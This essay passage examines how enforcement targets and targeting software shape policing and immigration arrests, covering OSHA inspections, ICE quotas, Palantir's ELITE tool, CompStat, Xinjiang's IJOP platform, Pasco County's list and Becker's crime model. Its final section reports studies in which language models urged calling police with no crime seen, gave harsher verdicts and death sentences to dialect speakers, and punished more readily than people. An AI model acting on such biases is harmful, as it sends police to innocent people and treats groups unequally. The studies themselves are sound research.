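Stashko regards this as support for hit-rate tests of prejudice, which assume that police maximise arrests. But the same finding is a bad sign for software that learns from officers' past decisions, because a system that copied those decisions perfectly would also maximise arrests. The study compares two simple models, so it can't show what any individual officer wants. Officers who want to reduce crime might still behave like arrest maximisers if their managers can see arrests more easily than prevented offences.

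### Fewer frisks and more guns per frisk

If officers search the most suspicious people first, the hit rate should rise when they make fewer searches. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) tested this using the start of the pandemic in 2020 and the protests after police killed George Floyd that year, both of which sharply reduced stops and frisks. Hit rates generally rose. The paper also found evidence that stops did not reduce crime, at least in the short run, which suggests that they had little deterrent effect.

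*Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) covers 16 large US cities. Between 2019 and 2023, the average rate of pedestrian frisks fell by about 45%, while the share of frisks that found a gun rose from 2.6% to 6.1%. In San Francisco, frisks fell from 46 to 12 a day per million residents and the share that found a gun rose from 2% to 8%, so officers found roughly as many guns with about a quarter of the frisks.

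The higher hit rate could mean that officers stopped frisking the people least likely to have guns. But in the Maryland model, hit rates rise because people carry more contraband when they expect fewer searches. Gun ownership also increased during the pandemic, which alone could have raised the hit rate. Abrams and Goonetilleke prefer the explanation that frisks became more burdensome for officers, who then frisked only the more suspicious people, but they don't claim to have proved it. A rise in the hit rate after a vendor's software is introduced is ambiguous in the same way, so the vendor would also need to show what happened to offending.

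The hit rate for contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, rose only from 27% to 32%, and in many cities it barely changed despite a large drop in frisks. This is probably because US law allows a frisk only when an officer suspects that someone is armed, so any drugs found are incidental. The definition of a hit also affects racial comparisons. In Washington, DC, officers found contraband at similar rates when they frisked Black and white pedestrians (19% and 17%), but they found guns twice as often when they frisked Black pedestrians (10% and 5%).

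Evidence is mixed on whether officers who search more often have lower hit rates, as the theory predicts. Abrams and Goonetilleke cite research on Texas state troopers in which those who searched more often had about the same hit rate as those who searched less. In Florida, officers who searched more had lower hit rates, but in Harris County, Texas, those who searched more had higher hit rates for white and Hispanic drivers. A developer therefore can't assume that an officer or system making fewer searches would drop the least promising ones first.

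### Where workplace inspections prevent injuries

Inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) provide much better evidence on the choice between risk and response, because for years the agency chose some of them at random. Each year it listed the workplaces whose injury rates had been highest two years earlier. Many local offices couldn't inspect their whole list, so software randomly picked which workplaces they would visit. Researchers could compare the inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones.

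Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% drop. The benefit to society was about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost.

They then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes these results:

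| Workplaces OSHA would inspect first | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rate two years ago (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries in past years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

Targeting the predicted effect works best, as theory predicts, and prevents about twice as many injuries as OSHA did. But targeting predicted injuries works nearly as well, and using a longer injury record achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. Conversable Economist explains that injuries in a single year fluctuate a lot, so one unlucky accident can put a workplace at the top of OSHA's list. The blog suggests that regulators might prefer a simple rule they can explain, even if a rule they can't explain would work slightly better.

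Some of the gain may also come from counting injuries instead of injuries per worker. A 9% reduction prevents more injuries at a large factory than at a small one with the same injury rate.

The advantage of targeting predicted effects may not be real. In a further check on the 2007–2010 lists, the researchers estimated that targeting predicted injuries would prevent 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at each selected workplace, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for predicted effects. The margins of error are too wide to say which rule is better. Effects are harder to predict because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection, whereas a model can be trained directly on the injuries in employers' records. Johnson and colleagues report that their injury model explained about 70% of the variation between workplaces.

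They also checked whether employers responded to the threat of an inspection. Workplaces just above the cut-off for OSHA's list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces that inspectors didn't visit, those above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it. The benefit seems to come from the visit itself, during which inspectors point out hazards and may issue fines. However, OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list, and it changed the cut-off most years, so employers may not have known about the threat. A published list might have had a different effect.

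### When risk is good enough

The number of offences or injuries a visit prevents is the number expected without it, multiplied by the share the visit prevents. A ranking by risk uses only the expected number. In the knife example, searching all of group A prevents 25% of its 200 offences, or 50, while searching all of group B prevents 75% of its 160, or 120. The risk ranking fails because the groups differ only slightly in risk, but searches prevent three times as large a share of offences in B.

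For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on OSHA's main list averaged 12.8 injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 across all private workplaces. To do as much good per worker, an inspection at an average workplace would have to prevent a share of injuries more than five times as large. That seems unlikely, so ranking by risk is a reasonable choice here.

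Ranking targets by risk is therefore good enough when risk varies much more between targets than their response to enforcement does. This is more plausible for workplaces, or for streets with very different numbers of robberies, than for large groups of people with similar offending rates. The risk estimates should also come from records that don't depend on enforcement, a condition that employers' injury logs mostly meet. If the estimates come from earlier searches, the agency is ranking by past hits, though it may think it is ranking by risk.

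Where these conditions don't hold, the agency has to measure the response. The most reliable way is to vary enforcement at random, as OSHA did and as a few police forces have done in trials of patrol software. The small share of random patrols that helps a force correct its crime data could serve this purpose too. Analysts could gradually learn where a patrol makes a difference by comparing reported burglaries on streets that got those patrols with reported burglaries on similar streets that didn't.

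## What happens when enforcement counts become the target

Governments often judge enforcement agencies by how many arrests or solved cases they produce, because these are much easier to count than prevented offences. Stashko's finding that police in US cities behave like arrest maximisers suggests that agencies can pursue higher counts even without a formal target. All qualifying cases add the same amount to a count, so an agency under pressure to raise it will start with the cases that take the least work. This is a form of Goodhart's law, and software that finds easy cases can make the problem worse.

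### The price of a difficult case

Suppose an immigration office has 400 officer-hours a week. Arresting someone with a conviction for violence takes 32 hours, because officers first have to find them. Arresting someone with no criminal record who lives at a known address takes four. The office makes as many of the difficult arrests as it can while still meeting its weekly target. With these invented numbers, the results are:

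| Weekly target | Hours per easy arrest | Violent offenders arrested | Easy arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 65 | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| 65, with targeting software | 2 | 9 | 56 |
| 140, with targeting software | 2 | 4 | 136 |

Raising the arrest target from 30 to 65 halves the number of violent offenders arrested, because arresting one takes as long as eight easy arrests. Software that halves the time an easy arrest takes reverses most of this drop, but only while the target stays at 65. If managers notice the spare capacity and raise the target to 140, the office arrests fewer violent offenders than it did without the software. If they ask for as many arrests as possible, it arrests no violent offenders, with or without the software.

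A targeting tool can free up time for serious cases if the agency's arrest target is fixed and achievable. If the target always exceeds what the agency can manage, the agency spends that time on more easy arrests.

### Immigration arrests in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Stephen Miller, then the White House deputy chief of staff, announced a goal of at least 3,000 immigration arrests a day. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ICE is arresting soaring numbers of immigrants with no criminal record* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the White House was pressing Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for at least 2,000 a day, a number it reached on four days. CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* reports that officials have since been told to aim for about 19,000 a week, or roughly 2,700 a day. Even in its record month, ICE averaged about 1,640 a day, so these targets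 have worked much like an instruction to arrest as many people as possible.

ICE arrests have risen, and their volume is not in serious dispute. Associated Press' *ICE reports record-high immigration arrests and deportations* (2026) gives 113,430 arrests for the fiscal year ending in September 2024, 239,890 for fiscal 2025 and 474,850 for fiscal 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, counted 43,900 arrests in June 2026, 50,208 in July, 50,925 in August and more than 48,000 in September, in a press release that Tulsa Today's *ICE Breaks Records* (2026) reprints. Kocher (2026), in *ICE's Summer Enforcement Surge Driven by People with No Criminal History*, uses records that outside researchers obtained and counts a similar 42,637 in June and 49,138 in July.

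Those records come from the Deportation Data Project, a group of academics who get ICE's data through freedom of information lawsuits. The project's own report, *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026), compares January 2026, when enforcement was near its peak, with the second half of 2024. Blair and Hausman have both done paid work for immigrants' rights organisations, but they publish their data and code. Overall arrests were 4.4 times as high in January 2026. Arrests of people with no conviction rose 8.7-fold, while arrests of people with nonviolent convictions doubled and arrests of people with violent convictions rose by 37%. These growth rates imply that people without convictions account for at least four-fifths of the increase.

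The locations of ICE's arrests also fit the mechanism. Before 2025, ICE mostly collected people from jails and prisons, which takes little effort because they are already in custody. Those transfers roughly doubled, but their number depends on how many immigrants the police have locked up. Street arrests rose 11-fold. These include arrests at immigration courts and at routine check-ins at ICE offices, where officers don't have to search for anyone. Julia Gelatt of the Migration Policy Institute told the Washington Post, whose story the Inquirer carried, that pressure for numbers leads ICE to arrest whoever is "easiest to locate on any given day".

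### No conviction, or no conviction and no charge

Reports on these arrests often confuse the share of people with no conviction with the share who have neither a conviction nor a pending charge. The first is always larger because it includes people awaiting trial. The table uses analyses of the same ICE records by FactCheck.org (*As ICE Arrests Increased, a Higher Portion Had No U.S. Criminal Record*, 2026), the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank) and the broadcaster Uno TV (*Deportaciones en 2026*).

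| Period | No conviction | No conviction or pending charge |
|---|---|---|
| First three months of Trump's second term | 55% | 22% |
| Three months to mid-October 2025 | 68% | 41% |
| 1 to 15 October 2025 | 71% | 45% |
| January to July 2026 | 72% | 43% |

July 2026 was the first month of Trump's second term in which more than half of those arrested had neither a conviction nor a charge. No such breakdown has appeared for August or September. DHS published its record totals in November without one, and The Korea Times' *ICE reports record-high immigration arrests and deportations* (2026) notes that the administration has largely stopped releasing the detailed statistics DHS used to publish monthly.

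A conviction is also only a rough guide to danger, since it may be for a minor offence. CBS News found that about 6% of people booked into ICE detention during Trump's second term had a conviction for a violent crime. The Independent's *Less than 14% of those arrested by ICE had violent criminal records* cites an internal DHS document that puts the share at just under 14% for the first year, but that figure counts charges as well as convictions and includes arrests by other immigration agencies.

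### The government's account

DHS says that it targets the "worst of the worst" and that nearly 70% of the people ICE arrests have convictions or pending charges. That percentage was about right for January to July 2025, when the share was 72%. In the same months of 2026 the share was 57%, yet a spokesperson still cited the earlier figure in August 2026. The spokesperson also objected that nobody had reviewed or audited the data behind the Post's story, although the data came from ICE.

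DHS also argues that some people without American criminal records committed crimes abroad, and that breaking immigration law is reason enough for an arrest. It has not published comprehensive evidence for the first argument. The second is stronger. About one in five people arrested between January and July 2026 without a conviction or charge already had a deportation order, and officials had named people with these orders as a priority from the start. Art Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, which wants stricter controls, adds that people without criminal records won't accept the government's cash offers to leave unless they face a real threat of arrest.

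If the goal is to remove as many unauthorised immigrants as possible, the count is a reasonable measure of that goal and has not displaced it. But officials usually say in public that the goal is to remove dangerous people, and the count is a poor measure of that. In the summer of 2025, Justice Department lawyers told a federal appeals court that nobody had directed ICE to meet a quota, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's announcement.

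It's less clear whether easy arrests have replaced serious ones. Blair and Hausman's figures show arrests of people with violent convictions rising slowly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the number of people with criminal histories whom ICE arrests each day is flat or falling. The two findings may differ because they cover different periods and define a criminal history differently. The Brennan Center also reports that ICE has more than doubled its officers. If so, even a 37% rise in arrests of people with violent convictions means about a third fewer such arrests per officer, although some of the new officers may still have been in training.

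### ELITE and the Oregon case

404 Media's *'ELITE'* revealed in January 2026 that the data company Palantir was building a tool for ICE that puts potential deportation targets on a map. Officers can open a dossier on each person and see a "confidence score" for that person's current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. 404 Media later published a version of the tool's user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. 404 Media concluded from internal material and an ICE official's sworn testimony that ICE uses the tool to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

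The score estimates whether officers have the right address, which helps them make arrests but is unrelated to how dangerous someone is. Suppose the map shows ten people on one street, each with a confidence score of 70%, and a man across town with a conviction for violence, whose only address has a score of 40%. If officers find everyone whose address is right, a visit to the street should yield seven arrests on average, and a visit to the man's address 0.4. A team with a daily arrest target would choose the street. Scores are probably highest for people who have lived in one place for years and given their address to public agencies. But officers could also use the map to find the man with the conviction, so its effect depends on what their managers ask of them.

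The testimony came from a lawsuit in Oregon, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. ICE arrested the first plaintiff in Woodburn on 30 October 2025. She challenged her detention the same day, and the judge ordered the officers involved to testify that December. Columbia Gorge News reports that the operation targeted areas instead of individuals, under quotas of eight arrests a day.

US law lets an immigration officer arrest someone without a warrant only if the person is likely to escape before the officer can get one. On 4 February 2026, the judge barred ICE from making warrantless arrests in Oregon unless the officer first assesses whether that individual is likely to escape. In his full opinion on 27 February, he found a pattern of arrests in the state without this assessment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. He also ordered ICE to report on its warrantless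 arrests every 30 days.

A week before the ruling, ICE's acting director had told officers much the same thing in a memo (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). But the judge heard from people like Victor Cruz Gamez, a 56-year-old grandfather with a valid work permit, whom ICE had held for three weeks. The government appealed on 6 April. Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*, from the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes a second appeal, which challenges the decision to let the case cover everyone in the same position.

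The injunction slows the easiest arrests by requiring an officer who comes across someone in a sweep to consider that person's circumstances before making an arrest. It does not ban ELITE or quotas.

Nobody has isolated ELITE's contribution to the change in whom ICE arrests. Over the same period, ICE gained money, officers, detention space and help from local police. The administration also dropped its predecessor's enforcement priorities and cancelled the protected status of hundreds of thousands of people. Any of these changes could have raised the share of arrestees without a criminal record. Comparing field offices that began using ELITE at different times would be a better test, provided they didn't receive new officers and targets when they began using it.

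### Children and England's justice target

England and Wales had a similar experience without any targeting software. In 2002 the government decided to raise the number of "offences brought to justice" from about 1 million a year, and later set a target of 1.25 million by 2007/08. A rape conviction counted the same as a caution for a playground fight or a warning for possessing cannabis. Police passed the target early, mostly through cautions and on-the-spot penalties, while the number of convictions barely changed.

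Children were some of the easiest cases, because they tend to offend in public and often admit what they did. In official youth justice statistics, the number of 10- to 17-year-olds receiving a first formal warning or conviction rose from roughly 88,000 in 2003/04 to about 110,000 in 2006/07. Rod Morgan, who chaired the Youth Justice Board until early 2007, blamed the target for bringing children into the system over things schools and parents used to handle.

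In 2008 the government narrowed the target to serious offences, and by 2010/11 the number of children entering the system had fallen to about 45,000. This is good evidence that the earlier rise came more from police decisions than from children's behaviour. It doesn't show how much of the fall came from dropping the old target, because ministers had also introduced a goal of *reducing* the number of children entering the system, which police could meet partly by dealing with children informally.

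### CompStat in New York

The New York Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. At regular CompStat meetings, senior officers questioned precinct commanders, often harshly, about the latest crime figures. The commanders' success depended on lowering the crime count, and the easiest way to do that was to change how officers recorded crimes.

The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired senior officers in 2008, and more than 100 of them said the pressure had led police to manipulate the figures. Some described searching eBay for stolen goods to find a price low enough to record a serious theft as a minor one. In 2013 a committee of former prosecutors appointed by the police commissioner found that classification errors tended to make crimes look less serious and could have an appreciable effect on some reported crime rates.

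The manipulation doesn't account for New York's fall in crime. Franklin Zimring, another criminologist, compared police figures with outside records, such as death certificates for murders and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that the two fell by similar amounts. But the manipulation could still distort a model's ranking of places if some commanders downgraded more thefts than others.

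### What counts as success for a traffic stop?

The Border Patrol units that choose drivers from financial data have the opposite problem, because nobody outside them knows what they are trying to maximise. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that the units are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams and exist in at least two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors. The agency's parent, Customs and Border Protection, won't say whether there are others, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

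In May 2026, one of these teams told the Montana Highway Patrol about a driver named Kyle Olson, whose finances fitted patterns it associated with drug dealing. An officer stopped him, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. Olson now faces charges of driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. The marijuana charge is for the kind of offence the analyst had predicted. A unit that counted arrests would also treat the driving charge as a success, even though it has nothing to do with his finances.

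An older Border Patrol programme uses number-plate cameras far into the country's interior to flag drivers by their routes. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) report very different accounts of how well it works. A former agent in California claimed that 85% of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful stop that relied on travel patterns alone. In Texas, a sheriff's deputy searched the car of Alek Schott, whom the Border Patrol had flagged after an overnight business trip. He found nothing, and said this happens "nine times out of 10". If he was right, 90% of stops turn up nothing, compared with the 15% implied by the California agent's claim.

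These accounts may describe different places and kinds of stop, and the records make them hard to check. Officers often cite a minor traffic offence as the reason for a stop and leave the tip out of their reports or mention it only vaguely. A fruitless search then looks like an ordinary traffic stop, so an outsider can't work out the hit rate, and software trained on these reports could miss many of its own mistakes.

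In Kingsville, Texas, police acting on a Border Patrol request searched a delivery driver's truck and found no contraband, but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the truck. His employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees. A unit that counted arrests or seizures would have recorded a success that day, and would have learned otherwise only by following the case for months.

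Customs and Border Protection says that law and policy tightly govern its use of the cameras, and that it uses them to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. Disrupting networks is a reasonable goal, but the agency has not published how it measures progress towards that goal.

### Signs of displacement and what to do about them

An agency or its overseers should suspect that a count has displaced the goal when they see several of these signs together:

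- The total grows much faster than the cases that matter most, as when ICE's arrests more than quadrupled and those of people with violent convictions rose by 37%.
- The agency announces totals but stops publishing what they consist of.
- Growth comes mainly from people who are easy to find, such as children or immigrants attending appointments.
- Recorded cases bunch just on the convenient side of a threshold, such as the value that makes a theft serious.
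- Measures the agency doesn't control, such as hospital admissions or victim surveys, fail to move with the count.

None of them is conclusive. A change in policy can shift the mix of cases deliberately, as it partly did at ICE.

The simplest remedy is to publish a breakdown of cases alongside the total. For immigration arrests, this would mean monthly counts of people with violent convictions, other convictions, pending charges only, deportation orders only, and none of these. The agency should publish counts as well as percentages, because it could raise its percentage of serious cases just by making fewer easy arrests. Pending charges need their own category because officers could otherwise improve the figures by charging more people with trivial offences.

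Another option is to give serious cases more weight in the count. In the invented office, pursuing a violent offender would raise the total only if that arrest counted for more than eight easy ones. With the software, it would have to count for more than 16, because the same 32 hours now yield twice as many easy arrests. An agency that adopts a targeting tool should therefore revisit its weights, since the old ones may no longer protect difficult cases.

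Agencies also need to record failures. Each tip from a targeting team should have a reference number that stays with it through the stop, the search and any court case, even when officers find nothing. People whose careers depend on a figure shouldn't have the final say in classifying the cases behind it. Auditors could re-examine a random sample of files each month and call some of the victims, which would have caught many of New York's downgraded thefts.

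## How an optimiser arrives at extreme measures

An arrest target affects which cases an agency pursues, but how severely or widely the agency acts depends partly on which costs the objective leaves out. Software that ignores the harm of detention, for example, may produce an *extreme recommendation*, an action far more severe or widespread than the people who set the objective would accept. This can happen without a malfunction, because the extreme action can be the correct answer to the problem the software's designers set.

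### What is a detention worth?

Suppose that 500 people in a city of 100,000 will each commit one serious offence this year. A model flags 1,000 people, each with a 5% risk, so 50 of the offences will come from this group. The other 450 will come from the remaining 99,000 people, whose average risk is about 0.45%. The only measure available is to detain someone for the year, which always prevents any offence they would have committed.

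Let $r$ be a person's risk and $v$ the number of detentions that preventing one offence is worth. Detaining the person brings an expected benefit of $rv$ at a cost of 1, so the system recommends it whenever:

$$r > \frac{1}{v}$$

| Price | People detained | Offences prevented | Detainees who would not have offended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention costs nothing | 100,000 | 500 | 99,500 |
| One offence is worth 30 detentions | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
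| One offence is worth 10 detentions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The answer depends on a price that no crime record contains.

The recommendation also changes abruptly. The system detains nobody if an offence is worth 19 detentions, but all 1,000 flagged people if it is worth 21. Above about 220, it detains the whole city. The objective adds up benefits and harms, so if detaining one flagged person is worthwhile, detaining all of them is too. Small errors in the forecast can matter just as much. If the flagged people's real risk is 3% and an offence is worth 30 detentions, the city detains 1,000 people to prevent offences worth only 900 detentions.

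The Cambridge index is based on sentences for guilty people. It wasn't designed to settle how many innocent people a city may lock up to save a life, and many people would refuse to set any such number. Its weight for murder equals 15 year-long detentions, so if an optimiser used the index to weigh detentions against murders, even a 5% risk of murder would not justify detaining someone for a year.

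A system can also choose severe measures because it has few options. Suppose the city could instead offer flagged people a support programme that costs a twentieth as much as detention and prevents 40% of their offences. At a price of 30, offering it to all 1,000 people brings a net benefit equal to the cost of 550 detentions, compared with 500 for detaining them. A system that can recommend only detention cannot select the support programme, even though its net benefit is higher.

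Real risk scores have had both harsh and lenient effects. In Virginia, software scored offenders' risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives to jail, such as probation, for those at low risk. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a study of more than 50,000 convictions in which judges using the scores imposed markedly less jail time, although they appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study of a pretrial tool whose cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsher than judges' own decisions.

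### Becker's model and its pull towards severity

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, set out the standard economic model of how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. The aim is to minimise the total social loss:

$$L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b\,p\,f\,O$$

- $O$ is the number of offences, which falls as punishment becomes likelier or more severe.
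- $D$ is the net harm the offences do.
- $C$ is the cost of catching and convicting offenders.
- $p$ is the probability that an offender is caught and convicted.
- $f$ is the size of the penalty, measured by what it costs the offender.
- $b$ is what society loses for each unit of penalty. It is close to zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above one for prison, which harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers money as well.

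Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker's model implies an optimal amount of crime, which is above zero because enforcement is expensive.

The optimiser also favours rare capture and very severe penalties. A 10% chance of a £1,000 fine, a 1% chance of a £10,000 fine and a 0.1% chance of a £100,000 fine all give an expected loss of £100. If offenders care only about this expected loss, all three policies deter them equally. The average penalty per offence, $pf$, is also the same, so the last term of the formula doesn't change. But catching fewer people saves money, so the total loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero and $f$ grows without limit.

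Becker recognised this implication. He also noted a common view that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. If so, cutting $p$ would weaken deterrence. Economists have since raised several other objections.

Stigler (1974) argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* for *marginal deterrence*, giving offenders a reason not to commit a worse crime. If robbery already carries the maximum penalty, a robber faces no extra penalty for killing a witness. Penalties therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, which keeps those for minor offences well below the maximum.

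Offenders also have limited wealth. Someone with £2,000 can't pay a £100,000 fine, so a 0.1% chance of being fined is an expected loss of only £2. To raise that to £100, the police would have to catch 5% of such offenders. Prison sentences don't depend on wealth, but they are limited by the offender's lifespan.

Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and the formula has no term for wrongful convictions. In a later lecture, Becker said the state should account for the likelihood of punishing innocent people. Such mistakes do far more harm when penalties are enormous. Wrongful convictions also weaken deterrence, since obeying the law no longer guarantees safety from punishment.

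Finally, the policy seems unfair. If 1,000 people commit the same offence and the police catch one, that person pays £100,000 and the other 999 pay nothing. All 1,000 faced the same expected loss beforehand, but most people would also care about how unequal the outcomes are.

These objections are good reasons to reject the extreme policy, but software that minimised $L$ would account for none of them unless its designers added the missing costs to $L$ or limited the penalties it could recommend.

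### The Xinjiang platform

The most severe documented response to a policing list was in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform analyses data on residents there and flags people as suspicious. In 2019 ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, published leaked documents, including bulletins on the platform's daily use.

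Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019) reproduces in English one bulletin covering four prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people. After checking them, the authorities criminally detained 706 and sent 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain another 5,508. The checks might have cleared the remaining 419, under 2% of those flagged.

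The figures for each prefecture help to separate the software's role from that of officials:

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 0 | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |

(The numbers flagged add up to 200 more than the bulletin's total, so the percentages are approximate.)

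All four prefectures used the same platform, but the share of flagged people who were confined was almost three times as high in Hotan as in Kezhou. This gap suggests that a flag alone did not determine what happened to someone, though the people flagged may have differed, or officials in Kezhou may have worked more slowly.

The regional party command's earlier *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports that the platform had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, added a handwritten note telling local officials to arrange examinations. Human Rights Watch describes a similar sequence behind a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu. The platform apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

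The software could search far more records than officials could read, so it made detention on this scale easier. But people decided what counted as suspicious, built the camps and made internment the usual response. The weekly figures count people flagged and confined, but not how many would otherwise have committed an offence. The authorities acted much as if detention did no harm, though there is no evidence that anyone built that assumption into an explicit objective for the platform.

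China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. Chinese officials describe the camps as vocational training centres that helped prevent terrorism. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the leaked documents were "very authentic".

### The Pasco County list

In Pasco County, Florida, the response was far milder, but the sheriff's office again seems to have given little weight to the harm it caused. Its programme began in 2011, according to Southern Legal Counsel, a legal group that later won a case over the programme's records. Analysts used arrest histories and other intelligence to list people they considered likely to offend, and deputies repeatedly visited those people at home. Brewminate reports that the Tampa Bay Times counted more than 12,500 of these visits.

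FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reports that Robert Jones said deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year. They arrested his minor son 16 times and Jones six times. Deputies visited Darlene Deegan, whose son was addicted to opioids, over three years, and she was fined $3,000 for petty code violations, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program* (2024).

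The sheriff's office also rated schoolchildren. Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program* reports that getting one D in a semester or having been the victim of a personal crime was enough to mark a student as "at risk".

The list identified people for deputies to visit, but it didn't require deputies to write tickets for tall grass. A former deputy said they were under orders to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue", according to the Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that represented Deegan and Jones. If the aim was to drive people out, constant visits were a rational way to do it. Pasco's crime figures would have improved even if someone moved to the next county and kept offending there. Analysts also used arrest histories, so arrests made during visits could help keep a person on the list.

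The visits probably didn't prevent much crime. The Tampa Bay Times found that property crime in Pasco fell by about as much as in nearby areas.

Four residents sued in 2021, and the sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the plaintiffs' law firm, reports that the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume the programme. According to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, a sheriffs' association fund would pay the $105,000 settlement, which is about $8 for each of the 12,500 checks. The lawsuit ended the programme, but such a small payment, made years later by someone else, would have given deputies little reason to visit less often.

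### Language models that recommend enforcement

Officers and prosecutors can now ask a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, what to do about a particular case without giving it explicit harm weights. Any trade-off it then makes between preventing crime and harming people comes from its training and the wording of the question.

Early tests found some strange trade-offs. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested three models on frames from 928 doorbell-camera videos, using separate prompts to ask whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators saw a crime in 39% of the videos.

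| Model | Said a crime was happening | Advised calling the police | Advised calling the police when annotators saw no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12% | 44% | 43% |

(All three figures for GPT-4 exclude its many refusals to answer.)

Calling the police without being sure of a crime can be sensible, since a call takes the resident little effort and could prevent a serious loss if a burglary is under way. But someone waiting at a door could face a frightening encounter with officers, and that risk seems to have had little influence on the advice. Jain and colleagues also found that, after allowing for what happened in each video, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even though the models had not been given the videos' locations.

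In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard American English. When the prompt described the defendant as a murderer, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard American English. Training on human feedback made the models' overt statements about Black people more positive, but did not noticeably reduce the prejudice that dialect triggered.

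Newer models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5, pairs of messages that differed only in dialect. All 19 rated the African American English versions as angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 rated them as toxic more often. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew when models compared two texts directly, as an officer ranking threats might ask them to do. But the effect can be small. In tests of ten models on housing decisions, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found dialect effects only modestly larger than the effects of trivial differences, such as liking red instead of blue.

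None of these 2026 studies tested models on verdicts, so they don't show whether current models would still convict speakers of African American English more often. However, they suggest that a model screening messages for threats could send police to the wrong people.

Models may also give too little weight to the cost of punishment. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared people with four models in a game where players could pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for humans. People punished less when it cost more, but the models were generally less sensitive to cost. The models' punishment also jumped as soon as a 15–15 split became 16–14 and then stayed high, like the sudden switch in the detention example. A game with small stakes is weak evidence about policing, and newer models may behave differently.

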